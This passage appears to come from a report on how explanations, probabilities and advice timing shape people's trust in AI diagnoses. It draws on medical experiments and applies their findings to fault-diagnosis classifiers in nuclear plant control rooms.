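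Seven seconds would hardly matter during a slow tube leak, but could matter if several alarms arrived together and the classifier kept changing its diagnosis, with a new explanation each time. Time pressure may also stop people from checking at all. The mammography researchers suggest this is one reason radiologists with heat maps still followed about one in six altered recommendations. The physicians in Prinster and Mahmood's study tended to trust diagnoses more quickly when they came with local explanations, whether or not the advice was right.

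None of these medical experiments varied the deadline, so they cannot show how much time pressure changes the effect of an explanation. A plant experiment could vary the deadline by using leaks of different sizes, then compare how often crews accept wrong diagnoses.

### Asking for a judgment first

Xu and colleagues recommend asking people for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, which might help if people defer to advice because it shapes their first impression. In their experiment, some participants judged each case before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice at once and later reconsidered the case with it hidden.

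Showing the AI's advice first made no significant difference to accuracy in the final round, for lay people or physicians. More participants met the study's definition of deferential when the advice came first, and the largest increase among physicians, 19 points, occurred with written explanations. But that measure is unreliable for the physicians, and the increase among lay people was not statistically significant. The preprint states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, while the published abstract says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

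In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, all the students recorded a judgment before they saw any advice, but explanations still did harm. Among students whose first choice was right, an average of 35.7 percent stayed with the correct medicine after wrong advice without an explanation, compared with 21.3 percent after wrong advice with one. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so recording a judgment may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

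The mammography results also suggest that delaying the advice helps little by itself. Without heat maps, the altered advice misled radiologists almost as often when they saw it second as when they saw it first, although the two rates measure slightly different behaviour.

Recording the crew's first judgment would still be useful in a control room because it would show when the crew and the classifier disagree. If the crew suspects a charging-line leak and the classifier then indicates a tube leak, the crew has two specific faults to check. The display could show immediately that the plant looks abnormal but withhold the fault name until the crew has entered its own diagnosis. However, the classifier may identify a fault well before the crew does, and withholding the name would lose that head start. A short time limit would reduce the delay, and the crew should always be able to reveal the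 name sooner.

### Showing uncertainty and contrary evidence

Some designers hope showing probabilities will make people more careful. Khanna and colleagues showed half their students a single recommendation and the other half the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 percent. The table shows the average percentage the students gave to the correct medicine when the advice was wrong.

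| Advice format | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single recommendation | 10.4 | 7.3 | −3.1 |
| Two choices with probabilities | 18.2 | 11.6 | −6.6 |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities amplify the harm of explanations, because the fall is larger in the second row. But students who saw probabilities did better under wrong advice than those who didn't, with or without an explanation. The difference between the two falls could also be due to chance. A fairer reading is that probabilities gave some protection and explanations removed part of it.

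Showing probabilities also had a drawback. When the advice was right, students with explanations gave 91.7 percent to the correct medicine if they saw two choices and 95.6 percent if they saw one. This drawback might be acceptable for an operator with two possible leaks, because seeing the second candidate gives them something else to check. It only helps if the classifier includes the true fault among its leading candidates.

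Another option is to show an explanation only when the AI is likely to be right. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, perfect selection would have raised the average gain from 3.3 to 4.6 points. In practice, they suggest using the AI's confidence to decide when to show an explanation. This would be risky with a plant classifier, because its softmax score can be high for an event absent from its training data. The operator would then see a persuasive explanation in one of the cases where it could do the most harm.

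Showing evidence against the diagnosis is a more promising remedy, but it is mostly untested. Xu and colleagues propose showing similar cases or conflicting features when a clinician disagrees with the AI, but they did not include such a display in their experiments. In the nursing experiment, data that contradicted the prediction had little influence beside the red bar. This suggests that contrary evidence has to be at least as prominent as the diagnosis, so a small negative score at the bottom of a table would probably not be enough.

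For a suspected tube leak, the display could put "steam-side radiation is normal" beside the fault name, in the same size type. The statement should come from the instrument and the procedure's entry conditions, so that it would still appear if the explanation method gave radiation a score of zero. The physical-flow filter does the opposite, hiding readings that do not fit the diagnosed event.

Contrary evidence could also make people reject correct diagnoses, for example early in a slow tube leak, before the radiation reading has risen much. The display would need to show how soon the reading should rise if the diagnosis is correct. An experiment should count these rejections as well as the errors the display prevents.

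Designers could also show only the evidence the AI has selected, without its diagnosis. In the nursing experiment, notes without a prediction had effects similar to those of predictions but weaker, so they did less good and less harm. This approach might suit a plant where accepting a wrong diagnosis is much worse than working without one.

### From single readers to control-room crews

Most participants in the medical experiments worked alone from a photograph, an X-ray or a short case description, and could not order another test. Licensed operators work in crews, follow written procedures and can consult instruments that the classifier doesn't use. A crew that doubts a diagnosis of a tube leak can ask a chemist for a water sample. Wrong diagnoses should therefore be easier to catch in a plant, provided that somebody asks for the sample before the crew settles on an answer.

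A crew can also discover its mistake from what happens next. If it isolates the charging line and the leak continues, the diagnosis was probably wrong. The participants in these medical experiments made a single final decision. The experiments may therefore overstate how long an accepted error would last in a plant, although even a brief error can be serious if the crew does something hard to reverse.

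Errors were far more common in the experiments than they would be with a good plant classifier. The AI was wrong on about a sixth of the skin photographs and about 30 percent of the X-rays and mammograms, whereas plant operators might see hundreds of correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists only ten correct suggestions to build trust, and wrong ones still misled most of the inexperienced radiologists. A long run of correct diagnoses could make operators less likely to check.

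Nuclear crews already train in simulators, where instructors could mix wrong diagnoses with right ones and afterwards show crews which evidence would have exposed each error. Most of the medical participants had no such opportunity. Pesapane and colleagues recommend similar training for radiologists, but these experiments do not test whether it works. Crews who see many wrong diagnoses in the simulator may also start to reject right ones in the plant, so instructors would have to guard against that.

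The exact percentages from these studies are not reliable predictions of how crews will behave, because the experiments used different tasks, people and explanations. A SHAP chart of plant sensors reads less smoothly than a paragraph and is less familiar than an X-ray, so it may persuade operators less, or it may be harder for them to check.
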